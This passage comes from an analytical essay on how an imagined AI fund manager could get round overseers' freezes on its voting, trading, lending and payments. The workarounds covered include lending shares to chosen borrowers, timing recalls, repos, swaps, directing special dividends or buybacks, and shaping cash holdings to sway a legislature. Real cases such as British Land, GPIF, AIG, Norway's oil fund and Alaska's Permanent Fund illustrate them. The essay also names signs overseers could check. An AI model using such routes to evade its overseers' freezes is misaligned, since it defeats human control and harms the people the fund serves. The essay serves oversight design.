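If the manager lends 100 shares, supporters of the merger must get at least 81 of them. If it lends all 400, they need 231, or only 58 per cent. The more the fund lends, the less it has to favour supporters, and a slight preference for certain borrowers is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. But without some preference, no amount of lending will pass the merger. If the lent shares split like the other votes, with 45 per cent in favour, lending all 400 would produce 450 votes for and 550 against.

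A manager that opposes the merger can use recalls instead. Suppose it lent the 100 shares to supporters months ago to earn the fee. The merger will pass if the manager leaves the loan in place and fail if it recalls the shares before the record date, even though the fund casts no vote either way. Owners normally recall shares before a meeting to vote them, so a manager whose votes are frozen would need another reason, such as having sold the shares.

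The freeze can also give some of the fund's votes to other people without the manager planning it. If the manager used to recall shares before important meetings, it no longer has a reason to. The shares stay on loan, and the borrowers, or whoever buys the shares from them, can vote. Overseers may cause this if they freeze the fund's votes without looking at its loans.

### Copying the other shareholders' votes

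Overseers choose how the frozen shares are handled by default, but changing the default may not solve the problem. One option is to vote the fund's remaining shares in the same proportion as everyone else's. This can't reverse a result, because it increases both sides by the same percentage. After the loan of 100 shares, the fund's remaining 300 would split 159 to 141, and the merger would pass by 529 votes to 471.

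Lending shares to supporters changes the result more when the fund's remaining shares copy the other votes than when they abstain. If they abstain, lending 100 shares turns a defeat by 60 votes into a win by 40, a swing of 100. If they copy the other votes, the same loan turns a defeat by 100 into a win by 58, a swing of 158.

The overseers could instead require a majority of all 1,000 shares, including those that abstain. This would stop the merger here, since 370 votes are far short of the 501 needed.

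| Shares lent by the fund | Remaining shares abstain | Remaining shares copy the other votes | Majority of all shares required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270–330, fails | 450–550, fails | 270 for, fails |
| 100, all to supporters | 370–330, passes | 529–471, passes | 370 for, fails |
| 100, split like the other votes | 315–385, fails | 450–550, fails | 315 for, fails |
| 231, all to supporters | 501–330, passes | 603–397, passes | 501 for, passes |

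As the last row shows, the manager must lend more shares under the stricter rule, but the method still works. The rule also makes ordinary decisions much harder, because any proposal needs 501 of the other holders' 600 votes when the fund abstains and lends nothing.

### What happens when a lender recalls shares

American borrowers formally have two business days to return recalled shares, according to Li and Zhu (2025) in *(Re)call of Duty*, but it often takes longer. Aggarwal and colleagues report that owners are generally advised to allow two weeks. American companies usually publish the agenda of an annual meeting after the record date, so owners have to decide whether to recall their shares before seeing it. Mergers and contests for board seats are easier to prepare for, since investors tend to hear about them in advance.

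A recall doesn't always take the vote away from the borrower. *Full Entitlement Voting*, published by CSFME, a research body that works on share lending, describes how agents avoid disturbing a loan. If another client owns the same stock and does not intend to vote, the agent can treat that client as the lender instead. The original lender gets shares back in time for the record date, and the borrower never learns of the recall.

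In the example, the supporters would then keep their 100 votes, so a manager that recalled shares to defeat the merger would achieve nothing. Overseers who ordered a recall to keep the fund's votes out of the decision could fail in the same way. The imagined fund would probably be harder to replace than an ordinary lender, though, because it owns so many of the shares that an agent would have few other clients who could supply them.

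Occasionally a lender can get a vote back without getting its shares back. When a broker can't find shares to return, the bank may accept a completed voting form for other shares, as CSFME explains. The lender can then vote while its own shares stay on loan. A freeze that covered only the votes of shares the fund holds would miss such a vote.

### What lenders do before a vote

Christoffersen, Geczy, Musto and Reed (2007) looked for signs that investors borrow shares to vote them, using data from a large lending agent for 1998 and 1999. Li and Zhu report that they found a sizable increase in lending on record dates and concluded that the market helped investors trade votes. The borrowing fee rose only slightly. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Christoffersen and his co-authors took this to mean that the price of a vote was zero, because owners willingly gave up their votes, and suggested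 that owners did so because some investors knew more than others about the question being voted on.

CSFME rejects the idea that hedge funds used such loans to manipulate votes. It argues that researchers mistook the reshuffling of loans before record dates for attempts to acquire votes. CSFME promotes better share lending and is not neutral, but the reshuffling it describes would produce extra loans on those dates.

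Aggarwal and colleagues found little extra borrowing by the record date in data for 2007 to 2009 that covered more than 85 per cent of the market. On average, 4.10 per cent of a company's shares were on loan 30 days before that date and 4.13 per cent on the day itself. But the proportion of shares that owners made available for lending fell from 24.09 to 22.16 per cent, and returned to its earlier level the next day. The drop was almost 40 per cent larger when the vote concerned corporate control. Where owners withdrew more shares, management received less support in the vote.

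Loans can also cluster around a date for reasons unrelated to voting. Aggarwal and colleagues found a large rise in borrowing fees around the date that determines who receives a dividend, and traced it to borrowers who wanted the dividend. An overseer who noticed a burst of loans would first have to check which date it preceded.

The data for 2007 to 2009 did not identify lenders, so researchers could not use them to see how an owner voted the shares it recalled. Li and Zhu could follow individual lenders, using filings by 2,563 American mutual funds that lent shares between 2019 and 2024. They counted a recall when a fund had a company's shares on loan at the end of one quarter and none on loan at the end of the next, but still owned some. This method also counts shares that borrowers chose to return, so Li and Zhu compared quarters with a record date to quarters without one, since borrowers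 have no obvious reason to return more shares before a vote.

Recalls were 1.3 percentage points more likely in quarters with a record date. Li and Zhu estimate that lenders otherwise recall about 6 per cent of loans in a quarter, so this is an increase of about a fifth. The increase was 3.6 points before votes on mergers and 7.1 points before contests for board seats. Li and Zhu roughly estimate that the funds gave up fees worth 0.12 per cent of the value of the shares they recalled.

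In contests for board seats, funds that had recalled shares were 8.8 percentage points more likely than other funds at the same meeting to back the dissidents (the shareholders proposing rival candidates). Funds that recalled shares also opposed uncontested management proposals more often, but mainly because they recalled shares before meetings at which other shareholders were unhappy too. They were no more likely to oppose these proposals than other funds at the same meeting.

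Li and Zhu also calculated how many close votes, meaning those within five percentage points of the threshold, would have gone the other way if the funds had left their shares on loan. If the recalled shares had instead gone to management's side, 22 of the management proposals that narrowly failed (12.2 per cent) would have passed. If every recalled share had gone the opposite way from the fund's actual vote, 20 (11.0 per cent) would have passed.

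Both figures depend on how the borrowers would have voted, which nobody knows. If they had left the shares unvoted, fewer results would have changed. Li and Zhu don't claim that recalls caused the outcomes, since funds could both recall shares and vote against management because a company is poorly run.

These funds recalled shares to vote them. A manager under a freeze would be recalling shares it could not vote, or lending shares so that somebody else could, and none of these studies examined an owner in that position. The studies show that recalls can matter in close votes, even though the average fund company in Li and Zhu's data owned only about 1.5 per cent of a company's shares, but they don't show that a frozen manager would misuse recalls. If the manager behaved like these funds, a freeze on voting would remove the extra recalls before record dates, so recalls that continued to cluster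 before those dates would need an explanation.

### Borrowed votes at British Land

In July 2002, the investment firm Laxey Partners openly borrowed votes at British Land, a UK property company. Laxey had put forward three resolutions for the annual meeting on 16 July. According to British Land (2002), two sought to override the company's normal authority to buy back its own shares. The third would have required the company to hand management of a substantial part of its property to outside firms. The board opposed all three.

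Laxey had a 2.9 per cent stake in British Land before it started borrowing shares, according to eProp's *Laxey Partners increases British Land stake to 9%*. On the day before the meeting, British Land used a legal power to demand details of Laxey's recent dealings. British Land announced that Laxey had replied that since 9 July it had borrowed 41.7 million shares, or 8.0 per cent of the company, and had bought none. British Land's *Holding(s) in Company* (2002) reported that by 23 July Laxey had returned 42.4 million borrowed shares and had an interest in only 0.93 per cent of the company.

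Laxey said this figure was wrong and put its interest on 24 July at 3.06 per cent, which British Land (2002) then reported. Most of that was in contracts for difference, which work much like swaps. The votes on the borrowed shares were empty on either figure, because a borrower that returns shares after a few days neither gains nor loses when the price moves. If Laxey's stake was the same at the meeting as a week later, it had about three votes for every share whose gains and losses it bore, even on its own figure.

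The resolutions failed. Shareholders other than Laxey cast votes worth only 3.4 per cent of the company for one of the buyback proposals, according to British Land's *Recent events and news*. Even if Laxey voted every share it owned or had borrowed, the votes for that proposal came from only about an eighth of all shares, and roughly two thirds of those would have been borrowed.

According to eProp, Laxey said the borrowed shares were stock that "other people weren't going to vote". The fund would not be voting its shares during a freeze either. At British Land, the loans turned the lenders' abstention into support for one side.

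John Ritblat, British Land's chairman, called the affair a disgrace. The Independent reported that the three lenders were understood to have apologised to the company. This suggests that they had not chosen Laxey for its views, and perhaps had not asked why it wanted the shares. The imagined manager could instead choose a borrower because it knew how that borrower would vote.

### Why Japan's pension fund stopped lending shares, and why it resumed

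Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), which manages about ¥250 trillion, stopped lending foreign shares in December 2019. One reason, according to GPIF's *Suspension of Stock Lending Activities* (2019), was that the fund could not see who the final borrower was or why it was borrowing. The other was that a loan transfers ownership. This left a gap in GPIF's holding, which it considered inconsistent with its responsibilities as a long-term investor. It expected its asset managers to vote all their shares and to talk to companies throughout the year.

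The suspension has ended. GPIF announced in March 2024, in *外国株式レンディングの再開について* (2024), that it would lend foreign shares again but had no plans to lend Japanese shares. Its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024* confirms that foreign lending resumed. A study commissioned by GPIF had found no sign that the suspension affected markets. It also found that many foreign pension funds lent shares while taking precautions against empty voting. GPIF still could not fully identify the final borrowers, but it decided that it could manage the risk by limiting how much it lent, making sure its agents could recall shares, and choosing agents that took steps to prevent empty voting.

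The board approved the plan by eight votes to one. Its minutes, published as *株式レンディングにおけるこれまでの議論の議事概要*, show that the custodian or lending agent decides on recalls. The law does not allow GPIF to give instructions about individual companies. The dissenting member argued that lending a share amounts to selling it for a limited time, so the law should treat the two alike. The member also thought that GPIF's ability to counter empty voting was limited if it could not order a recall itself.

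If a fund's votes are frozen, it could be useful to bar its manager from choosing which companies' shares to lend or recall. The manager then couldn't easily use loans to decide the vote on a particular merger. But it also couldn't get shares back if it discovered that a borrower intended to misuse the votes.

During the same discussions, a GPIF executive said that lending contracts now ban empty voting. Such a ban would have covered Laxey's loans, but it might not stop the merger in the example. If the borrower sold the 100 shares to a supporter, the supporter would own them outright and bear their gains and losses, so its votes would not be empty. The fund would still gain or lose with the price of the same 100 shares, while the borrower would lose money if the price rose.

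Another board member raised a simpler rule, under which shares are never left on loan over a voting date. A small number of institutional investors follow it, according to the minutes. For the imagined fund, the relevant date is the record date. If all 400 of its shares had to be back by then, the manager could not lend votes to supporters or choose which borrowers to take them from. GPIF did not adopt the rule, and one of its executives had warned that recalls and lending limits could reduce its income considerably.

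## Trading or lending frozen: owned companies, loan collateral and swaps

A freeze on trading stops the manager from buying and selling for the fund. But the companies the fund owns can still buy and sell for themselves, and a manager with 60 per cent of a company's votes can choose the directors who decide what it does.

### Letting a company do the trading

The company from the merger example has 100 million shares at $40 each, so the fund's 60 million are worth $2.4 billion. Suppose the manager thinks this stake is too large and wants to sell 6 million shares for $240 million, but the overseers have frozen trading.

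The directors the manager elected could instead sell one of the company's divisions for $400 million and pay out the money as a special dividend of $4 a share. The fund receives $240 million. The company is now worth $3.6 billion, or $36 a share, and the fund's holding is worth $2.16 billion. Leaving aside tax and fees, the fund has the same cash and the same amount at stake in the company as if it had sold shares, but it keeps 60 per cent of the votes instead of falling to 54 per cent.

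The directors could also spend the $400 million on a buyback, in which a company purchases its own shares and cancels them. The result depends on whose shares it buys:

| What happens | Fund's shares (millions) | Fund's votes | Value of holding ($m) | Cash received ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 100 | 60% | 2,400 | 0 |
| Fund sells 6 million shares (frozen) | 54 of 100 | 54% | 2,160 | 240 |
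| Company pays a special dividend of $4 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 2,160 | 240 |
| Company buys a tenth of every owner's shares | 54 of 90 | 60% | 2,160 | 240 |
| Company buys 10 million shares from other owners only | 60 of 90 | 67% | 2,400 | 0 |

In the last row, the fund's stake grows although the fund has bought no shares. To reach two thirds by buying shares itself, it would have had to buy 6.7 million of them for $267 million. The stake can grow this way without any plan by the manager. If the company bought 2 million shares a year from other owners, the fund would hold two thirds after five years, enough to pass a merger alone under a rule like the Italian one in the Mediaset case.

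After a spin-off, in which a company hands a division to its shareholders as a separate company, the fund would own 60 per cent of both companies and bear the same gains and losses as before. That would change only when somebody bought the new company. In a cash merger, every share normally turns into cash once shareholders approve the deal, without any owner having to place an order to sell. A manager that can vote for the merger can therefore dispose of the fund's whole stake.

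The manager can also buy through companies the fund owns. If the fund owns 60 per cent of a company that spends $500 million on a rival, the fund's share of that investment is $300 million, and its directors control all of it. The fund's companies can also trade with one another. If the fund owns 60 per cent of one company and 90 per cent of another, and the first sells the second a factory worth $1 billion, the fund's interest in the factory rises from $600 million to $900 million. If one of the fund's companies is an investment firm, that firm could trade the shares that the fund is barred from trading.

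The special dividend completely defeats the freeze if the overseers wanted to keep the fund's money in the company. If they wanted to protect a weak stock market from heavy selling, the freeze still works, because nobody has sold a share.

### Boards, minority shareholders and time

Selling a division takes months, and replacing a board that refuses to sell may take months too, so an AI fund manager could hardly use this route to get around a two-week freeze. But selling 6 million shares at the careful pace of 20,000 a day would have taken 300 trading days, so for a holding this large, having the company sell a division may be faster.

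Directors owe their duties to the company and may not run it for the convenience of one owner's portfolio. In the United States the board alone decides on dividends, and in Norway shareholders cannot vote for a larger dividend than the board accepts. Most countries also forbid a payout that would leave a company unable to pay its debts.

The other shareholders have the strongest protection when the fund gains at their expense. If one of the fund's companies sold a factory cheaply to another, the seller's other shareholders could sue, and many countries require independent directors or the other owners to approve such deals in advance. Shareholders have much less reason to object to a special dividend, which pays everyone the same amount per share. This is a problem for overseers because a special dividend is also the workaround that most closely copies a sale.

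All of this leaves public records. An investigator could compare companies that the fund controls with similar ones in which it holds little. If only the controlled companies started paying special dividends after the freeze, the manager's contacts with their boards would be worth examining.

### The purchases inside a lending power

If trading is frozen but lending is not, the manager can still lend shares and invest the cash it receives as collateral. The lender usually owes the borrower interest on that cash, so leaving it idle would lose money. A manager that lends shares worth $400 million at the usual 102 per cent collateral receives $408 million, which it can use to buy bonds or other companies' shares. The fund still bears the gains and losses on the lent shares, so it has in effect borrowed money to invest.

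Lending can also partly replace a frozen power to sell. If short sellers borrow 5 million of the fund's shares and sell them, the price may fall much as if the fund had sold. A manager could use this to make a threat to executives credible, but not to reduce its risk, because the fund bears the loss.

Real funds lend on a large scale. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026) lists 1,373 billion kroner of shares and 1,173 billion kroner of bonds on loan at the end of June 2026, together about 11 per cent of the fund. The balance sheet shows 1,749 billion kroner of secured borrowing and 1,516 billion of secured lending. This suggests that the fund re-lends most of the borrowed cash against collateral, which is a cautious way to use it.

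### How AIG invested its collateral

The American insurer AIG was much less cautious. Its life insurance subsidiaries lent out bonds they owned, mainly to banks and brokers, and took cash as collateral. By the end of 2007 they had lent $75 billion of securities and put 65 per cent of the cash into mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of the repayments on large pools of home loans. These paid more than short-term government debt, but the home loans had years to run, while anyone borrowing AIG's bonds could return them at short notice and ask for their cash back. The arrangement worked as long as new borrowers replaced those who left.

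As American house prices fell in 2008, mortgage-backed securities lost value and became hard to sell. Borrowers returned the bonds they had borrowed from AIG, and they rushed to do so in September as doubts about the company grew. AIG could not sell its mortgage securities to repay them without taking enormous losses. Another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, also faced demands for collateral on derivatives tied to mortgages. The Congressional Research Service (2009) named these two businesses as the main sources of the losses that brought AIG down. Financial Products was largely unregulated, but state regulators supervised the insurers that had lent the bonds.

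On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In October it offered to borrow bonds from the insurers in exchange for up to $37.8 billion more in cash, replacing the borrowers who had left. It then set up a company, Maiden Lane II, and lent it money to buy the insurers' mortgage securities. Maiden Lane II paid about $20 billion for securities with a face value of about $39 billion. The New York Fed closed the October facility when it created this company, according to GAO (2011), a report by Congress's audit office.

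The amount AIG owed its borrowers fell from more than $82 billion to about $3 billion by the end of 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. The programme lost at least $21 billion in total, which would have threatened the solvency of some of the life insurers without the rescue. The public cost of the lending programme alone is hard to isolate. The Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* gives a cash loss of $12.52 billion on the aid AIG received from TARP, the Treasury's crisis programme, and cites a broader estimate of $15 billion.

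As part of the AIG rescue, a trust acting for the Treasury paid $0.5 million for shares that carried 77.9 per cent of the company's votes, according to GAO. A lender to a company in trouble can ask for control as a condition of the loan, and the imagined manager could do the same while its own votes were frozen.

Nobody had frozen AIG's trading, and its insurers were seeking a higher return rather than trying to avoid a rule. The case shows how large an investment business a lending programme can contain, but it doesn't show how often a manager would use one to replace frozen trading.

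A fund whose trading is frozen must still repay cash collateral when borrowers return its shares. If they return $10 billion of shares and the collateral is invested in bonds, the overseers have to let the manager sell about $10.2 billion of bonds, and the manager chooses which. The manager can also force such a sale by recalling the loans. To prevent this, overseers could require the cash to be kept in deposits and short-term government debt, or they could accept only securities as collateral and forbid the manager to use them. Either rule would reduce the fund's income from lending.

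### Rebuilding a loan from two trades

When the overseers freeze lending but not trading, the manager can get the effect of a loan through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which one party sells securities and agrees at the same time to buy them back on a set date at a set price. Suppose the manager wants supporters of the merger to hold 10.5 million of the fund's shares on the record date. It sells them the shares for $420 million and agrees to buy them back two weeks later for $420.6 million. The difference is two weeks' interest at about 4 per cent, most of which the fund can earn back on the cash. Because the repurchase price is fixed, the fund still bears any change in the share price, while the supporters have the votes.

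The sale to a bank combined with a total return swap, which the manager could use when its votes were frozen, works here too. The three arrangements differ mainly in how the fund gets its shares back:

| Arrangement | Who can vote the shares | Who bears price changes | How the fund gets the shares back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share loan | The borrower, or whoever buys from it | The fund | By recalling them |
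| Repo | The buyer | The fund | On the agreed date |
| Sale and total return swap | The bank, if it keeps the shares | The fund | Only by buying them again |

A swap therefore does most of what a loan does, but it carries no right to recall the shares. It also leaves the vote less certain, as TCI found at CSX, where some of its banks preferred not to vote at all.

A repo takes the form of two sales, so an order that mentions only loans might miss it. Norges Bank Investment Management lists its counterparty exposure from securities lending (139 billion kroner) alongside that from repos (11 billion), and an overseer with such a list could see repos rise as lending fell. But these figures can change a lot without a freeze. In the first half of 2026, with no freeze on lending, the value of the Norwegian fund's shares on loan rose by 36 per cent and the value of its bonds on loan by 45 per cent,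 so a rise of a third in repos after a freeze would not by itself prove much about whether the manager was working around it.

Lending is even easier to imitate. If a company issues $300 million of bonds and the fund buys them all, the fund has lent the company $300 million. The manager could also buy the company's headquarters and lease the building back to it. Overseers could limit the manager to bonds that already trade between investors, since buying those gives the issuer no new money. The clearest sign of a disguised loan would be a new bond with a single buyer, on terms no other investor would accept.

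### Norway's suspension of ethical exclusions

Norway's suspension of ethical exclusions is a real example of a partial freeze on a public fund's trading. On 4 November 2025, 85 of the Storting's 169 members voted for the suspension and 17 against, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The full resolution is in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025). It also halted decisions to put companies under observation, but it did not change the lists of unacceptable products and conduct.

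The bank could still sell shares under its ordinary mandate or to keep Norway from breaching international law, a risk the ministry considered low but could not rule out. The Storting even asked for faster reactions when a war or similar event changed conditions in a country. Because the freeze covered only one reason for selling, it is harder to check than a ban on trades.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said Norway suspended its oil fund's ethics rules to avoid a forced sale of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). He feared that the sale of Caterpillar would become a "template". Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) valued the technology holdings at risk at up to $230 billion. The government's white paper,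 *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2026), states that the fund is a financial investor and not a tool for other policies.

*The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticised the message, interpreting it as a promise that a company can be too large to exclude, whatever it does. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a critical report by the trade union confederation LO, called the change the most extensive since 2004 and relayed warnings about politicisation and secrecy from former heads of the Council, among others.

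Some cases were unfinished when the freeze began. Norges Bank was still carrying out five exclusions it had already decided on, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. The Council had recommended 17 exclusions during 2025, and the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* explains that any recommendation still undecided on 7 November became only information for the bank. The Council sent one more risk assessment before the end of the year. It planned to keep its existing threshold, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, but the new rules stopped it from publishing these assessments.

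Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026) reports no new exclusions but does not say how often the fund followed up the Council's assessments with dialogue, votes or risk-based divestments (sales on financial grounds). MyJoyOnline's report that no divestments followed is still the most direct evidence that such sales did not replace exclusions.

Other figures show little sign of a shift either. Governance and sustainability came up in 47 per cent of the fund's meetings with companies in 2025 and in 43 per cent in the first half of 2026. This measure is crude because it includes talks about dividends and executives' pay. The number of risk-based divestments in 2026 would be a better measure. In 2025, 19 of the 58 risk-based divestments concerned markets with a significant risk of human rights violations, so the financial and ethical grounds already overlapped before the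 freeze. A sharp rise in that category would be a reason to look closer.

Individual sales would be weaker evidence. Eleven companies left the fund in 2025 while the Council was still investigating them, but the fund also cut its holdings from 8,659 companies to 7,201 that year, so some of those exits were probably unrelated to the investigations. Outsiders can no longer make this comparison properly because they don't know which companies the Council has named since November 2025.

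There was also little reason to expect substitution. Norges Bank Investment Management's task is to earn a return, and the exclusions were a duty imposed by others. Excluding companies for their products had lowered the cumulative return of the fund's share index by about 3.5 percentage points since 2006, while excluding them for their conduct had raised it by about 1.1 points. Suspending exclusions therefore did not hinder the manager's task. The Council cared about exclusions but had no power to sell shares. In the imagined fund, one AI system might both care about exclusions and be able to trade.

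The temporary arrangement may become permanent. In October 2026, the state committee proposed that the Council keep assessing companies but lose its right to recommend exclusions, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The committee also favoured investing again in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that belong to the non-proliferation treaty. The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, argued that the old model had kept politics out of decisions about individual companies, and said he would resign if the government adopted the proposals. The government expects to present its own plan in spring 2027.

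## Payments frozen: using liquidity to press for a decision

When the overseers freeze disbursement, someone else (say, the legislature) has to decide on payments, because households and the state still need the money. The manager can no longer pay anyone, but it still chooses what the fund holds, which affects how much the fund loses when it has to raise cash. The manager can therefore raise or lower the cost of a payment before the legislature votes on it.

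### What a payment costs when cash is short

Let D be the payment, C the cash the fund has at hand, and h the discount at which it can sell its other assets in time. If C is smaller than D, the fund has to raise the difference. An asset worth $1 brings in only 1 − h dollars, so the fund must sell assets worth (D − C)/(1 − h), and it loses the fraction h of their value:

loss = h(D − C)/(1 − h)

Suppose the legislature is considering a $40 billion payment to households and the discount is 20 per cent. A fund holding $30 billion in cash would lose $2.5 billion. If the manager had already cut the cash to $5 billion, the fund would lose $8.75 billion.

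The legislature can approve the payment in either case, but if its members would accept a loss of up to $5 billion, they will approve it in the first case and reject it in the second. Their decision changes from approval to rejection when cash drops below $20 billion. If the manager would have refused the payment before the freeze, the freeze has made no difference to households, and leakage measured by that outcome is complete.

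A manager that favours the payment can do the opposite and build up $40 billion in cash before the vote. The payment then causes no loss at all and looks free. It isn't, because cash usually earns less than other assets. If the difference is four percentage points a year, the costs look like this:

| Cash held ($bn) | Assets sold to make the payment ($bn) | Loss on the sale ($bn) | Return given up by holding the cash for a year ($bn) |
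|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 43.75 | 8.75 | 0.2 |

The effect in the last column is easy to miss because it appears as a slightly lower return for the whole fund, and much of it may already have happened by the time the legislature votes.

The manager can also make a payment look unavoidable. Suppose it wants the state to rescue a large building company that has a $10 billion loan from the fund due in June. If the manager refuses to renew the loan, the legislature has to choose between a rescue and a bankruptcy.

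Low cash can be sensible, though. Holding $5 billion instead of $40 billion saves $1.4 billion a year and costs $8.75 billion if the payment goes ahead, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of payment that year is below 16 per cent. But low cash also makes the payment less likely, so a manager that forecasts a rejection and cuts its cash accordingly may cause the rejection it forecast.

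The legislature could also misread the $8.75 billion loss. Most of it is a gain for whoever buys the assets cheaply. The fund may also have cheaper ways to pay. If it could borrow the missing $35 billion for a year at 5 per cent, it would pay $1.75 billion in interest and have time to sell its assets at better prices. A manager that told the legislature only about the quick sale would be presenting only the most expensive option.

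### Few buyers for a very large owner

The other owners can buy only a small part of the fund's holdings at a time, which also limited the manager's threat to sell. So the discount would probably be large even if the manager did not care what the legislature decided.

Even the fund's cash may be less liquid than it looks. If it is deposited in banks that the fund largely owns, withdrawing $40 billion would force those banks to raise the money, perhaps by cutting their lending. Foreign government bonds would be a safer reserve.

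Illiquidity of this kind comes with the fund's size, so on its own it proves nothing about the manager. A drop in cash soon after the legislature took over payments would be stronger evidence if the expected payments had not changed. The manager would also need to explain large purchases of hard-to-resell assets shortly before a vote.

### Commitments, realised gains and payments outside the fund

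The manager could cut its cash from $30 billion to $5 billion by promising $25 billion to an infrastructure fund that ties up its investors' money for ten years. This wouldn't look suspicious, because long-term investors make such commitments all the time. But an investor that wants to leave early usually has to find someone to take over its stake, often at a discount, so a promise made during a freeze of a few months could restrict the legislature for years.

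The manager has another route if the law allows the legislature to pay out only realised gains. Suppose the fund has two holdings now worth $14 billion each, and it bought the first for $10 billion and the second for $14 billion. Selling the first would give the legislature $4 billion to pay out, while selling the second would raise the same amount of cash but give the legislature nothing to pay out. The manager could also sell a third holding at a loss to cancel the gain on the first. Or it could sell the first holding and buy it back at once, which would create a spendable gain while leaving the portfolio as it was.

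A rule based on interest and dividends gives the manager a similar influence, because companies that reinvest their profits add to the fund's value but not to its income. Minnesota's Permanent School Fund may pay out only interest and dividends. Lawmakers put an amendment on the November 2026 ballot that would raise payments from about 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of the fund's value. CBS News' *Minnesota voters could send more money to schools from perpetual fund* reports supporters' complaint that payments stayed mostly flat while the fund nearly quadrupled in value over 15 years. CBS News' *Minnesota voters will decide if schools can draw more from $2.3B fund* says the amendment's sponsors presented it as more money for schools without higher taxes. Opponents answered that future pupils might get less. Nobody suggests that Minnesota's managers chose their investments to influence the payments,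 but the case shows that a payment can look cheap when its cost comes later.

Some money can reach households without passing through the fund. If households own a quarter of a company and it pays a dividend of $4 billion, they receive $1 billion directly. A manager that still votes the fund's shares can influence how much companies pay. An electricity company that the fund controls could also give each of its 5 million customers a $400 rebate. This would give households $2 billion without a vote in the legislature, but only the company's customers would receive it.

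### Alaska's spendable account

Investment decisions at Alaska's Permanent Fund affect how much lawmakers can spend. Voters created the fund in 1976 through a constitutional amendment that sets aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains its two accounts. The constitution bars lawmakers from spending the Principal, but they can spend the Earnings Reserve by a simple majority. Only realised income (dividends, interest, rent and the net profit from sales) flows into the Earnings Reserve. The corporation invests both accounts as a single portfolio and credits each with a proportional share of the unrealised gains.

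The legislature has drawn on the reserve every year since it adopted the current system in 2018. The draw pays for public services and an annual dividend to residents, and makes up more than 66 per cent of the state's general fund revenue. A formula caps the draw at 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, so the timing of sales has little effect on how much the formula allows. But the timing can determine whether the money is available, because lawmakers can't draw more than the reserve contains.

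The fund was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), and $87.9 billion a month later, according to its *Committed to Alaskans*. The $4 billion difference is about the size of the draw for the new budget year.

| Part of the fund ($bn) | 30 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
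|---|---|---|
| Principal: deposits | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Principal: unrealised gains | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Reserve: set aside for the next draw | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reserve: set aside to protect the Principal from inflation | 0 | 1.7 |
| Reserve: other realised income | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| Reserve: unrealised gains | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Suppose the corporation had sold assets at the end of June on which the fund had gained $1 billion. Before the sale, about $800 million of that gain would have belonged to the Principal and $200 million to the reserve. The sale would have moved the $800 million from the protected Principal to the spendable reserve without a vote. Realising every gain in the fund would have moved $14.4 billion and raised the reserve from $18.1 billion to $32.5 billion.

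In practice the corporation could move much less than that at short notice. *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska* (Rietveld, 2024), a paper for the fund's trustees, noted that private assets such as property and unlisted companies had accounted for more than three quarters of unrealised gains in recent years. Selling these assets quickly can mean accepting a large discount. If the proportion was still similar, selling all the listed shares and bonds would have moved at most about $3.6 billion.

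Rietveld also examined the effect of selling the corporation's entire listed portfolio every year to fill the reserve. With average returns, most of the extra income arrived in the first year, and there was hardly any by the fourth. In a bad market the policy made things worse, because the fund had already used up the gains that would have offset its losses, and the reserve bore the full loss. Trading costs would also reduce the annual return on these investments by about a quarter of a percentage point. Rietveld considered forced sales a last resort that helped today's Alaskans at the expense of later ones.

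The idea came up because the reserve was running low. In June 2023 it held 2.9 times the next year's draw. Around that time, Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund Corp board again warns that the fund is running* reported trustees' warnings that a market crash could leave the state without spendable money within months, although the whole fund was worth $78 billion. By June 2026 the reserve had recovered to about 4.5 times the next draw, a little above the fourfold buffer that Rietveld suggested. It had taken in $8.2 billion of realised income over the year, and lawmakers had skipped the usual transfer to protect the Principal from inflation, which would have taken an estimated $1.5 billion from the reserve.

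None of these sources accuses the corporation of timing its sales to influence lawmakers. The corporation says it manages the fund for long-term returns and does not treat realised gains as a target. Its trustees have repeatedly asked for a reform that would end this influence. An AI manager with its own view of what the state should spend might be less willing to give up that influence.

### The proposal for a single account

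The trustees want a constitutional amendment that merges the two accounts and limits the annual draw to the fund's long-term return after inflation, which they put at 5 per cent. Realising a gain would then no longer affect how much could be spent. Using values from March 2025, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation calculated for lawmakers that the amendment would raise the share of the fund protected by the constitution from 73 to 95 per cent. The 73 per cent figure excludes the Principal's unrealised gains, presumably because a sale would make them spendable.

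The trustees have backed a merger since 2000, but lawmakers had not agreed to put it to the voters when the Petersburg Pilot published *Permanent Fund could run out of spendable money in three years* (2023). Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins now supports the idea and intends to push for an amendment.

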